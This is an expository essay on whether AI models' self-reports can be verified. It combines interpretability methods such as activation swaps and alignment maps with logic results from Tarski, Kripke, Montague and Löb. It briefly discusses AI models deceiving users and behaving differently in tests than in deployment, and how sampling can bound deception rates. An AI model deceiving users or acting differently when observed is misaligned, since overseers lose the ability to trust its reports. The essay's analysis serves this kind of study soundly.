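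Swapping is a stricter test than the probes in the grammar research because a swap has to change the output. A probe can find information in the activations that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues construct a small network where this happens. They also applied their method to two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, in examples full of words like "every", "no" and "not". One model got 88% right and partly followed the structure of a logical procedure for the task, while the other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

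If Claude "carried the 1" when it added 36 and 59, as it claims, some part of the network should hold the carry. Researchers could test this by copying that part's activity from a run on 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry, into a run on 36 + 59. If the claim is true, the answer should change from 95 to 85.

### If every mapping is allowed

The test's result depends on which mappings are permitted. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate activations and adds them all in a single final step. A researcher might map "the sum of the first two" to the first two activations together. Copying both from the run on (4, 0, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, which matches the report that the network adds the first two numbers first. Copying the last two gives 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, and copying the first and third gives 4 + 2 + 9 = 15, which match the reports that name those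 pairs. All three reports pass, even though the network never adds a pair. They would all fail if the mapping had to send a partial sum to a single activation.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a general version of this problem. They argued that if an object runs a program whenever its states can be matched in some way to the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another, and many hoped that such requirements would solve the problem.

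Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for neural networks they do not. Their theorem concerns *alignment maps*, which are reversible ways of re-describing a layer's activations, as s and z re-describe h₁ and h₂. If any alignment map is allowed, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions, in the sense that all interchange interventions come out as the algorithm predicts. Language models seem to come close to meeting them:

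- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one. This is true of texts of finite length.
- No layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost certainly holds for transformers, the standard design for language models, when their parameters are freshly random, provided the numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round them.
- Every layer can still lead to every possible output. This may fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.
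- The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order, which is likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The condition about losing information is important because, if every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, and an unrestricted map can assign to them whatever the algorithm would have computed from it. The false report about the network with h₁ and h₂ could be ruled out only because the network's activations did not distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (2, 1, 3).

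In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names occur. With a powerful alignment map, itself a small neural network, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In such cases, the map presumably performs the computation attributed to the model.

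The self-report "I carried the 1" might therefore also pass. If Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the five conditions on addition problems, some alignment map would make the result of every swap match the report, so a report like this can be false only if there are limits on which maps are allowed.

### Which mappings should count

One proposal is to allow only linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, as in s = 2h₂ − h₁. Under this limit, the random language models no longer fit. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the names task, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after training, roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes another case where a linear map worked. A network had learned to judge whether two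 pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. Researchers couldn't find the obvious algorithm (check each pair, then compare the results) in any group of neurons, but a simple rotation of the activations, which is a linear map, revealed it.

But networks may not store everything linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed clearly non-linear codes, and a test limited to linear maps would wrongly reject a true report about them. Allowing only linear maps also leaves some ambiguity, because picking out two of three activations, as in the network that keeps x, y and z apart, is also linear.

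Another proposal is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their powerful mapping on one set of names, it failed on different names. Geiger, Harding and Icard make prediction central to their reply. They accept that an unrestricted mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this explains much. If a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to cope with arrows too. A mapping built for one set of inputs gives us no reason to expect it to work on others. They cite evidence that quantities located with linear maps help predict what a model will do when a task is altered, for example by giving prices in Turkish lira.

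On their view, a network can have many true algorithmic descriptions, and how well each one explains the network depends partly on what people want to predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a single underlying explanation, which other explanations can match more or less closely. The three rival reports about the network that adds in a single step suggest that swaps alone won't identify that underlying explanation.

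The disagreement matters less for a report like Claude's, because the words restrict the mapping. "Carried the 1" means the same thing in 36 + 59 as in 47 + 25, so a researcher can fit a mapping for the carry on some additions, keep it fixed, and test it on others with different digits. If the mapping fails there, the report is false at the algorithmic level, even if an unrestricted mapping could fit a single sum. "I care about your security" restricts the mapping much less, because the words don't describe an agreed procedure and there is no list of cases in which the caring must have the same effect.

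## Whether Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out accurate self-reports

Once a researcher has settled what the words in a self-report refer to, the report is either true or false. Sorting all its reports into true and false ones, using only the language it writes them in, would be harder for a system. Tarski proved in the 1930s that a formal language able to express basic arithmetic contains no *truth predicate* for itself, an expression that applies to all of its true sentences and no others. Several papers from 2026 use this theorem and related results to argue that AI systems can't fully know themselves.

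### The diagonal lemma

The sentence "This sentence is false", called the Liar, can't be true, because then it would be false, and it can't be false, because then it would be true. Self-reference alone doesn't cause the contradiction, since "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. Serény (1999), in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, makes the same point with "'consists of four words' consists of four words". He also explains how to make a sentence refer to itself without the word "this", by filling the gap in an expression with the expression's own name.

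This works in arithmetic too. The language of arithmetic has signs for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, along with "not", "and", "every" and "some". Its sentences are only about numbers, so Kurt Gödel gave each formula a number to serve as its name. Write ⌜A⌝ for the number of the formula A. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula θ(x) with one gap, x, there is a sentence G such that

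Q ⊢ G ↔ θ(⌜G⌝).

Here Q is a weak theory containing elementary facts about addition and multiplication, ⊢ means "proves", and ↔ means "if and only if". So for any property of numbers that the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property. The construction has three steps:

1. Let d be the operation that takes the number of a formula A(x) and returns the number of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence we get by filling the gap in A with A's own number. This is a mechanical operation, and arithmetic can express it.
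2. Let B(x) be the formula θ(d(x)).
3. Let G be the sentence B(⌜B⌝).

The definition of B makes G equivalent to θ(d(⌜B⌝)). Here d(⌜B⌝) is the number of B(⌜B⌝), which is G itself, so G is equivalent to θ(⌜G⌝).

### The undefinability theorem

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S for every sentence S, as Convention T requires.

1. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x). This gives a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).
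2. True works for every sentence, including λ, so True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ.
3. Therefore λ ↔ ¬λ, which is a contradiction.

So there is no such formula. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) gives essentially this proof and shows that the theorem and a version of the diagonal lemma about truth imply each other. *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) states the result without mentioning truth. Whatever formula we choose in place of True, the full set of equivalences is inconsistent with Q, so no consistent theory that includes Q can include them all, even as axioms.

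The same pattern underlies many other results. Following William Lawvere, Yanofsky presents it as a table of verdicts in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003). One example is a puzzle about adjectives that describe themselves. In this small version, each row shows which of the quoted words an adjective describes.

| | "polysyllabic" | "monosyllabic" | "English" |
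|---|---|---|---|
| polysyllabic | **yes** | yes | yes |
| monosyllabic | no | **no** | no |
| English | yes | yes | **yes** |

If we reverse the entries on the diagonal, we get "no, yes, no". This sequence differs from every row in at least one place, so it belongs to none of the three adjectives. It belongs to "heterological", which describes exactly those adjectives that don't describe themselves. We can't consistently add "heterological" to the table, because its diagonal entry would have to be the reverse of itself.

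The argument needs an operation that changes every verdict, as "not" swaps "true" and "false". Adding a third verdict, "meaningless", doesn't block the argument, because an operation can turn "true" into "false" and the other two into "true". If the verdicts are probabilities, ordinary negation isn't enough, because it replaces p with 1 − p, which leaves 0.5 unchanged. But a rule that turns every probability of 0.5 or more into 0, and every lower one into 1, changes them all, so the contradiction still arises in any language that can express this rule.

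### From the theorem to self-reports

An argument against accurate self-reports might go like this:

1. A model's self-reports are sentences of one language, such as English.
2. To report on itself accurately, a model must be able to tell which of its reports are true, and for that it needs a truth predicate for English.
3. English can name its own sentences and has the word "not".
4. A language with these resources has no truth predicate of its own.

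Therefore no model can report on itself accurately.

English can name and negate its own sentences, but Tarski's theorem may not apply to a language as inexact as English. Even if it does, it could show at most that the English word "true" doesn't satisfy every equivalence of the form "'S' is true if and only if S". Saul Kripke later constructed formal languages that contain their own truth predicate by leaving sentences like the Liar without a truth value.

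Even if the theorem applies to English, the argument fails, because an accurate report doesn't need a truth predicate. A model that writes "I added the ones first" describes its computation and makes no claim about any sentence. The language L, which has names for the Moon and the Sun, has no word for truth, yet (Fb ∧ ¬Fa) is a true sentence of L. The argument would also imply that people can't make accurate reports in English, but a cook can truthfully say "I added the salt twice".

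A truth predicate becomes useful when a system makes a general claim about its reports, such as "Everything I told you about my reasoning was true". But this claim covers only a limited set of sentences. Suppose the model has made three reports, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and that we write them in a formal language that can name its own sentences. Take the formula

T(x): (x = ⌜S₁⌝ ∧ S₁) ∨ (x = ⌜S₂⌝ ∧ S₂) ∨ (x = ⌜S₃⌝ ∧ S₃),

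where ∨ means "or". T applies to exactly those of the three reports that are true, and it belongs to the same language as they do. The diagonal lemma still gives us a sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝). But λ can't be one of the three reports, or the contradiction would return. So T doesn't apply to λ, which makes λ true. T misses this truth, but its job was only to cover the three reports.

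### Bounded truth predicates and richer languages

A truth predicate can also cover infinitely many sentences. Logicians sort the sentences of arithmetic by their *quantifiers*, "there is a number" and "for every number". Quantifiers with an upper limit, such as "for every number below 100", don't count, because the cases can be checked one by one. A Σ₁ (existential) sentence has the form "there is a number such that …" and a Π₁ (universal) sentence has the form "for every number, …", where the rest of the sentence can be checked for any given number. A Σ₂ sentence begins with "there is" and continues with "for every", and each further switch between the two raises the level by one.

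For every level n, arithmetic has a formula that is a correct truth predicate for all Σₙ sentences. *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, 2026) notes that this predicate can itself be a Σₙ formula, so it need be no more complex than the sentences it covers. Every sentence of arithmetic has some level, so one of these predicates covers it. Tarski's theorem rules out only a single formula that covers all levels. The negation of the Σₙ predicate is a Πₙ formula, and applying the diagonal lemma to it gives a Πₙ sentence, which is just outside the predicate's range.

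A richer language can define truth for all the levels at once, as English did for L. For the whole of arithmetic, a language that can also describe sets of numbers is enough. A researcher can likewise judge a model's reports in terms of activations and interventions, which the reports don't mention. Defining truth for the richer language requires a still richer one, and so on.

Turing studied a similar series for proofs. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it, each step adds to a theory the statement that the theory is consistent, and the next step starts from the stronger theory that results. If someone chooses the steps well, every true Π₁ sentence becomes provable at some stage. Solomon Feferman later showed that a stronger kind of step does the same for every truth of arithmetic. However, no program can always tell which ways of continuing the series are valid, so none can be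 relied on to choose the extensions.

### What changes for a finite model

Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, while a language model can read only texts up to a certain length. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) puts the vocabularies of current models at 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and room for L tokens of text can read roughly V^L texts. This number is finite, so in principle a formula like T could list every sentence among them. The formula would be far too long for the model to read, and so would any sentence that spelled it out.

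A short sentence can still be impossible for a checking procedure to judge correctly, because the sentence can refer to that procedure by name. Suppose a model, M, must answer "true" or "false" to every sentence of up to twenty words, and always gives its most probable answer. Consider the sentence "M does not answer 'true' to this sentence." If M answers "true", the sentence is false, and if M answers "false", the sentence is true, so M is wrong either way. If M were allowed not to answer, it could avoid the error, but the sentence would then be true and M would not have identified it as true. No finite model can therefore give a correct verdict on every sentence. But this proof shows failure only on sentences constructed around M's own verdicts, and a report about how M added two numbers is not such a sentence.

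Finiteness also helps, because a program can check a safety property of any one finite system by exhaustive search, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The problem becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always give the right answer, only when a single method has to cover all possible finite systems. The search may still take too long in practice. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

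### Existential and universal claims

Tarski's theorem is about what a language can define. For self-reports, it matters more which truths a mechanical procedure can recognise, and Cantone and colleagues address this question for arithmetic. They consider a predicate K that meets three conditions:

- A program can list the sentences that K applies to, one after another, though the list may never end.
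- K applies only to true sentences.
- K applies to every true sentence in some chosen class.

Such a K exists for existential sentences. For example, a program can test "There is a number whose square is 1,369" by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add the sentence to its list when it reaches 37. The number 37 is a *witness*, a single case that establishes the claim. By dividing its time among all existential sentences, the program will eventually list every true one and never list a false one.

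No such K exists for universal sentences, such as "No square number ends in 7", which no single number can establish. To show that there is a true universal sentence K does not apply to, we apply the diagonal lemma to ¬K(x), which gives a sentence G such that G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝). If K applied to G, G would be true, because K applies only to truths. But then, by the equivalence, K would not apply to G. So K doesn't apply to G, and by the equivalence G is true. G is also universal, because it is equivalent to the claim that the program does not list G at any step.

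Cantone and colleagues show that this result is equivalent to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and don't claim to strengthen it. The result sets a tighter limit than Tarski's theorem, since arithmetic can define truth for universal sentences even though no program can list the true ones. They also stress that it doesn't make any particular truth unknowable. A mathematician may be able to prove a sentence that K misses, and a suitable K exists for any finite class of sentences, however complex they are.

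Their paper concerns arithmetic, so it applies to self-reports only by analogy. A model's statement "I used the hint here" is like an existential claim, because it means that somewhere in this computation the hint affected the answer. A researcher could confirm it with one successful test, such as replacing the activations that carry the hint and seeing the answer change. "I would never deceive a user" is like a universal claim, because it covers every conversation the model could have. One deceptive answer refutes it, but no number of honest answers can prove it.

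Some reports that sound modest are universal in this sense. "I chose the hotel because it is near the station" names one factor, which a researcher can test for, but "That was my only reason" rules out every other factor. Denials are also universal, since "I didn't use the hint" means that the hint made no difference anywhere in the computation. Confirming that a report is faithful is therefore usually easier than confirming that it is complete.

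The analogy is imperfect because K misses G as a result of how we constructed G, whereas "I would never deceive a user" doesn't refer to any checking procedure. Gödel's theorem therefore gives no reason to think this particular claim can't be proved. Some universal claims have short proofs. For example, we can prove that no square ends in 7 by checking ten cases, because the last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number squared. To prove in this way that a model never deceives, researchers would have to find some property of the network that settles the question for huge groups of prompts at once.

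### Checking every prompt

Without such a shortcut, the number of cases is the obstacle. For a fixed model with a limited context, "never" covers only finitely many prompts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts just ten tokens long is

100,000¹⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰.

That is a million times the number of chess positions. A computer that tested a trillion prompts a second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most of these prompts would be gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be ten billion prompts of ten tokens, which is few enough to test, but 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of a hundred tokens. Many real conversations are much longer.

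Random sampling can support a weaker claim. If testers draw a million prompts at random and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million. This holds only for the kind of prompts they sampled, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand deceptions in a billion conversations. The tests could therefore justify a model's report that it very rarely deceives users in conversations like those tested, but not a report that it would never deceive a user.

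### Broad claims about AI

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't certify that it is one. The paper defines AGI by an agent's performance on a specified range of tasks and then applies Rice's theorem. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, then by this theorem no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Majumdar concludes that no agent can contain a procedure that correctly decides, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI.

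Rice's theorem would support this conclusion if the agents could be any programs at all, including ones that run forever. But Majumdar's agents have fixed limits on time and memory. If the tasks are also finite in number and length, a program could run each agent on all of them.

The paper's summary goes further and states that an agent with finite resources can't certify *itself*. This doesn't follow, even if we accept the earlier result. A procedure may be right about one agent, although no procedure is right about all of them. For example, a program that always prints "yes" is right about any agent that is an AGI, including one that contains the program. Its answer would be worthless as evidence because it prints "yes" for every agent, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a correct answer.

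Majumdar also gives a Tarski-style argument. It starts from the claim that no program can decide which agents are AGIs, and infers that no sound theory has a formula it can prove for exactly those agents. Programs that halt are a counterexample to this inference. No program can decide which programs halt, yet even the weak theory Q can prove "this program halts" for every program that does, and for no others. The sentence means that a record of a finished run exists, so the record of an actual finished run is enough to prove it.

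A second paper, *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026), treats the reasoning part of a generative model as a formal theory. It assumes that the theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. On these assumptions, every extension of the theory leaves some sentence undecided, and the theory's language can't define its own truth. Both conclusions are correct, but a language model may give contradictory answers on different occasions, so its outputs may not form a consistent theory. Even if they did, an undecided sentence of arithmetic wouldn't prevent the model from reporting correctly that it had used a hint.

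Buono makes the broadest claim, that no AI system can come to understand its own fundamental limits by itself. On this view, if a model writes that its ability to generalise is limited, the idea must have come from people. Buono's main theorem covers rule-based systems that are consistent and can encode statements about their own derivations. If such a system also meets the usual conditions of Gödel's theorem, there is indeed a true sentence that it can't derive.

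The broad claim drops the requirement that the system be expressive enough. Its proof assumes that a system that represents itself would need infinitely many nested levels. The diagonal lemma shows this is wrong, because G is a finite sentence that refers to itself by its number. Formal theories can even prove theorems about their own limits. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, proves that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.

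In an appendix, Buono concedes that a language model may not be expressive enough for the main theorem to apply, and that it may contradict itself across prompts. He replies that a model combined with a proof checker could meet the conditions. But the theorem would then give one specially constructed sentence that the combination can't prove. A self-report such as "I often get long multiplications wrong" is an ordinary claim about behaviour, which a model could base on a record of its own mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that writes this sentence has drawn on such evidence or is repeating its training text, because theorems about undefinability or incompleteness can't settle that.

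## Whether a system can vouch for its own reports

After describing how it reached an answer, a model may add a report about that report: "My stated reasoning is honest." Calling the reasoning honest includes calling it true, so the assurance relies on the concept of truth, which Tarski's theorem restricts. To vouch for a short list of reports, a model needs only a truth predicate for that list. But in English an assurance can also cover itself, and an agent can claim that everything it believes is true. Logicians have studied when such claims are harmless and when they lead to contradictions.

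### Kripke's construction

In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how a language can contain its own truth predicate if some of its sentences have no truth value. His method starts with a predicate, "is true", that is undefined for every sentence, and extends it in stages. Take four sentences:

- F: Snow is white.
- A: F is true.
- L: L is not true.
- H: H is true.

L is the liar, and H is the *truth-teller*. At each stage a sentence is true, false or undefined. "Not S" is undefined if S is. "S and R" is false if either part is false, even if the other is undefined, but it is true only if both parts are true. At each new stage, "is true" applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage, does not apply to those that were false, and stays undefined for the rest.

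| Stage | F | A | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | true | true | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | true | true | undefined | undefined |

At stage 0 only F has a value, because it doesn't contain the predicate. At stage 1 the predicate applies to F, which makes A true. L and H never get a value, because each needs one from the stage before.

In a full language the process takes longer. "A is true" becomes true only at stage 2, and some sentences get a value only after infinitely many stages. But no sentence loses its value, so the process eventually stops assigning new ones. At this *fixed point*, "S is true" has the same value as S for every sentence S. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, which concerns languages where every sentence is either true or false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Reference and Paradox*, 2008).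 Sentences that have a value at this fixed point, such as F and A, are called *grounded*.

There are other fixed points. If we start with a predicate that applies to H, then H is true at stage 0, so the predicate still applies to it at stage 1, and H stays true at every later stage. If we start with a predicate that doesn't apply to H, H stays false. Both choices are consistent, and no fact about the world favours either. Neither choice is consistent for the liar sentence, L. If the predicate applies to L at stage 0, L is false there, so the predicate doesn't apply to it at stage 1, which makes L true, and its value keeps flipping.

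### Is "this report is honest" a truth-teller?

Suppose a model writes, "I compared the two dates and chose the earlier one. This report is honest." If "honest" just means "true", what would make the second sentence true depends on what "this report" refers to.

If the assurance refers only to the first sentence, it has the same form as A, and facts about the network determine whether it is true. Bolander (2006), in *An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference*, summarises Donald Perlis's principle that we should check whether S holds in the world before recording whether "S is true" holds. Here, a researcher could swap the activations that represent the dates, see whether the answer changes as the report predicts, and then judge the assurance. With the truth-teller, the researcher would have nothing to check before recording a result.

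If "this report" refers to both sentences, the report R has the form

R: C, and R is true,

where C is the claim about the dates. If C is false, R is false, by the rule for "and". If C is true, R has the same value as "R is true", so it behaves like the truth-teller and remains undefined in Kripke's construction. Facts can therefore refute a report that vouches for the whole of itself, but they can't make it true. A reader loses nothing by ignoring the part about R and checking C.

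"My stated reasoning is honest" usually means that the steps the model wrote down match the steps that produced its answer. This is a claim about the network, so it is grounded once the words have an agreed interpretation. Most assurances users ask for are of this kind. But a grounded assurance can still be uninformative. If a model adds the same assurance to its false reports as to its true ones, the assurance is not evidence of whether a report is true.

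The form of a sentence doesn't always show whether it is grounded. In Kripke's example, Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false," and Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Suppose everything else Jones has said about Watergate is true, and Nixon has made four other assertions about it. If all four are false, Jones is right whether or not Nixon's statement about him is true, so that statement is true. If exactly two are false, we get a paradox. If Nixon's statement about Jones is true, only two of his five assertions are false, so Jones is wrong and the statement is false. If it is false, three of the five are false, so Jones is right and the statement is true. Two AI models that comment on each other's reliability could produce the same paradox, depending on how many of their other reports are accurate.

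In Kripke's solution, the language at the fixed point can't express that the liar is undefined. If it had a word for "undefined", it could form the sentence "This sentence is false or undefined", which is true if and only if it is false or undefined. Kripke conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", since saying which sentences are undefined takes a richer language.

### Agents that trust their own beliefs

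An assurance can also cover everything an agent believes. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, imagines a robot that moves blocks and stores its beliefs as formal sentences. If the robot is introspective, it also stores sentences about its beliefs, such as "I believe that the black box is on the floor". Bolander argues that if the robot trusts its introspection, it will accept "I believe S if and only if S" for every sentence S. This is Convention T with "I believe" in place of "is true", and it leads to a contradiction in any system that contains arithmetic.

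But those equivalences assume much more than reliable introspection. They imply that the robot believes every truth and no falsehoods, whereas an agent can be right about what it believes and still be wrong about the blocks. This leaves open whether weaker assumptions also lead to contradictions.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that assumptions about knowledge can lead to a contradiction. Their *knower paradox* uses a sentence like "Nobody knows this sentence." If it were false, somebody would know it, and since people can only know what is true, it would be true. So it must be true. But we have just proved it, so we know it, which makes it false.

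Montague (1963) turned this into a theorem. Write K⌜S⌝ for "the agent knows S". Any theory that contains basic arithmetic and the following four principles is inconsistent:

- A1: If K⌜S⌝, then S. What the agent knows is true.
- A2: K⌜if K⌜S⌝, then S⌝. The agent knows each instance of A1.
- A3: K⌜S⌝ for every theorem S of arithmetic, including theorems of pure logic.
- A4: If K⌜if S, then R⌝ and K⌜S⌝, then K⌜R⌝. The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.

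The derivation starts from the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬K⌜λ⌝.

1. Suppose K⌜λ⌝. By A1, λ is true, so by the equivalence ¬K⌜λ⌝. The supposition contradicts itself, so ¬K⌜λ⌝.
2. By the equivalence again, λ.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used only arithmetic, logic and one instance of A1. By A3 and A2 the agent knows all of these, and by A4 it knows what follows from them, so K⌜λ⌝.
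4. This contradicts step 1.

Beliefs can be false, so A1 doesn't hold for them. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an agent can still end up with inconsistent beliefs if it merely *believes* that its beliefs are true. His argument replaces K with B, for "believes", drops A1, and adds that if the agent believes S, it believes that it believes S. It uses a sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬B⌜λ⌝. The agent believes "if I believe λ, then λ" and "if λ, then I don't believe λ". Together these imply "I don't believe λ", so the agent believes that too, and therefore believes λ. By the added principle, it then believes "I believe λ". It now believes a contradiction, from which everything follows, so it believes every sentence.

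These results are about idealised agents. A language model doesn't accept every theorem of arithmetic or draw every consequence of what it has written, so neither proof shows that a model that vouches for its beliefs must contradict itself. A sensible agent can also easily avoid the contradiction by giving up the belief that all its beliefs are true. A historian, for example, can believe every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a few mistakes.

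### Restrictions that restore consistency

Another way to avoid inconsistency is to keep the principles but apply them to fewer sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that A1 to A4 are consistent if S and R must be *regular* sentences, meaning translations of sentences from modal logic. In modal logic, "the agent knows that" attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. A regular sentence can express that the agent knows that it knows that snow is white. But modal logic has no counterpart of the diagonal lemma, so λ isn't regular. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later extended the result to a larger class of sentences.

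Other restrictions limit which sentences S can be used in the equivalence "S is true if and only if S". Bolander's robot accepts this equivalence with "I believe S" in place of "S is true". Tarski allowed only sentences that don't contain the word "true", which also excludes harmless ones such as "It is true that it is not true that 9 is prime". The following restrictions allow more sentences.

| Proposed by | Sentences that the equivalences cover | A sentence they leave out |
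|---|---|---|
| Perlis; Feferman | those where "true" is never inside a negation | "'I used the hint' is not true" |
| Bolander | those that never combine "true" with "every" or "some" | "Everything I reported is true" |
| Bolander, combining the two | those where "true" is never inside a negation when combined with "every" or "some" | "Some of my reports are not true" |

A system can still form the sentences in the last column, but it can't rely on the equivalence for them. Under the combined restriction, it can use the equivalence for "Everything I reported is true" but not for its denial, which is awkward for a system that is supposed to admit mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it isn't clear how to identify exactly which sentences cause trouble. Restrictions based on a sentence's form exclude too much, since Nixon's and Jones's remarks are usually harmless.

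### Löb's theorem

For a formal system, the natural assurance is "whatever I prove is true". Let Z be a system that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □S for "Z proves S". The assurance then consists of all sentences of the form □S → S. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if Z proves □S → S, then Z proves S.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in Z", which arithmetic can express, and "Santa Claus exists" with S.

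The proof uses three facts about □, which hold for all sentences A and B. If Z proves A, then Z proves □A. Z proves that if A → B and A are both provable in Z, then so is B. Z also proves □A → □□A. Now assume that Z proves □S → S.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C such that Z proves C ↔ (□C → S).
2. Inside Z, suppose □C. Then by step 1, □(□C → S), and so □□C → □S.
3. □C also implies □□C. So Z proves □C → □S.
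4. Z proves □S → S by assumption, so it proves □C → S.
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to C, so Z proves C, and therefore proves □C.
6. From steps 4 and 5, Z proves S.

Suppose Z proved, for every sentence, that if Z proves the sentence, then it is true. Z would then prove "if Z proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore give this assurance only for sentences it already proves, where the assurance adds nothing.

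Löb's theorem also settles whether the counterpart of the truth-teller, "Z proves this sentence," is true. Call this sentence E. Since E is equivalent to □E, Z proves □E → E, so by Löb's theorem it proves E. E is therefore true, whereas the truth-teller could be either true or false.

A formal system stronger than Z can prove that everything Z proves is true, but it can't prove this about its own proofs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why this limit interested AI safety researchers. If an AI system replaced its own code only after proving that the new version's proofs were trustworthy, each version might have to use weaker mathematics than the one before.

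Some formal systems can prove a weaker assurance about their own theorems. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, replaces "true" with "assertible", meaning that reason compels us to affirm the sentence. Weaver accepts "if S, then S is assertible" but rejects "if S is assertible, then S", because we have no outside guarantee that our best reasoning will never produce a contradiction. Peano arithmetic with this predicate added can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which is weaker than proving that they are true.

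### Proof and track record

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about all its proofs, and most assurances about self-reports are weaker than that. Suppose researchers check a random sample of 1,000 reports in which a model claims to have used a hint, and 950 are correct. They can be confident that the rate for reports of this kind is within about two percentage points of 95%. This evidence allows for exceptions and doesn't depend on the model's own word. The model could cite this result to support the claim "About 95% of my reports of using a hint are correct," and Löb's theorem wouldn't affect that claim. Honesty training might raise the rate, but researchers would have to measure it again.

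Even without Löb's theorem, a system's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one stating that everything it proves is true, so such a proof can't reassure someone who doubts the system. A language model's unsupported assurance that its reports are reliable has a similar weakness, because the same network produces both the reports and the assurance. Whatever leads it to misdescribe its reasoning may also lead it to misdescribe how reliable its reports are.

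### Allowing a small error

Ordinary assurances can be more or less confident, and several logicians have asked whether a formal system can avoid the paradoxes by giving every sentence a probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took this approach in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that Kripke's approach, by contrast, leaves too many sentences undefined, including many non-paradoxical ones about the system itself.

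Let P(S) be the probability that the system gives S. The language contains a symbol for P, so the system can also give probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Ideally, for all fractions a and b,

a < P(S) < b if and only if P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

The system would then be certain of exactly the true statements of this form about its own probabilities. This is impossible, because a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1" leads to a contradiction. If P(G) < 1, the system is certain that P(G) < 1 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the system is certain of G and therefore certain that P(G) < 1, so by the principle P(G) < 1.

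Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction:

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

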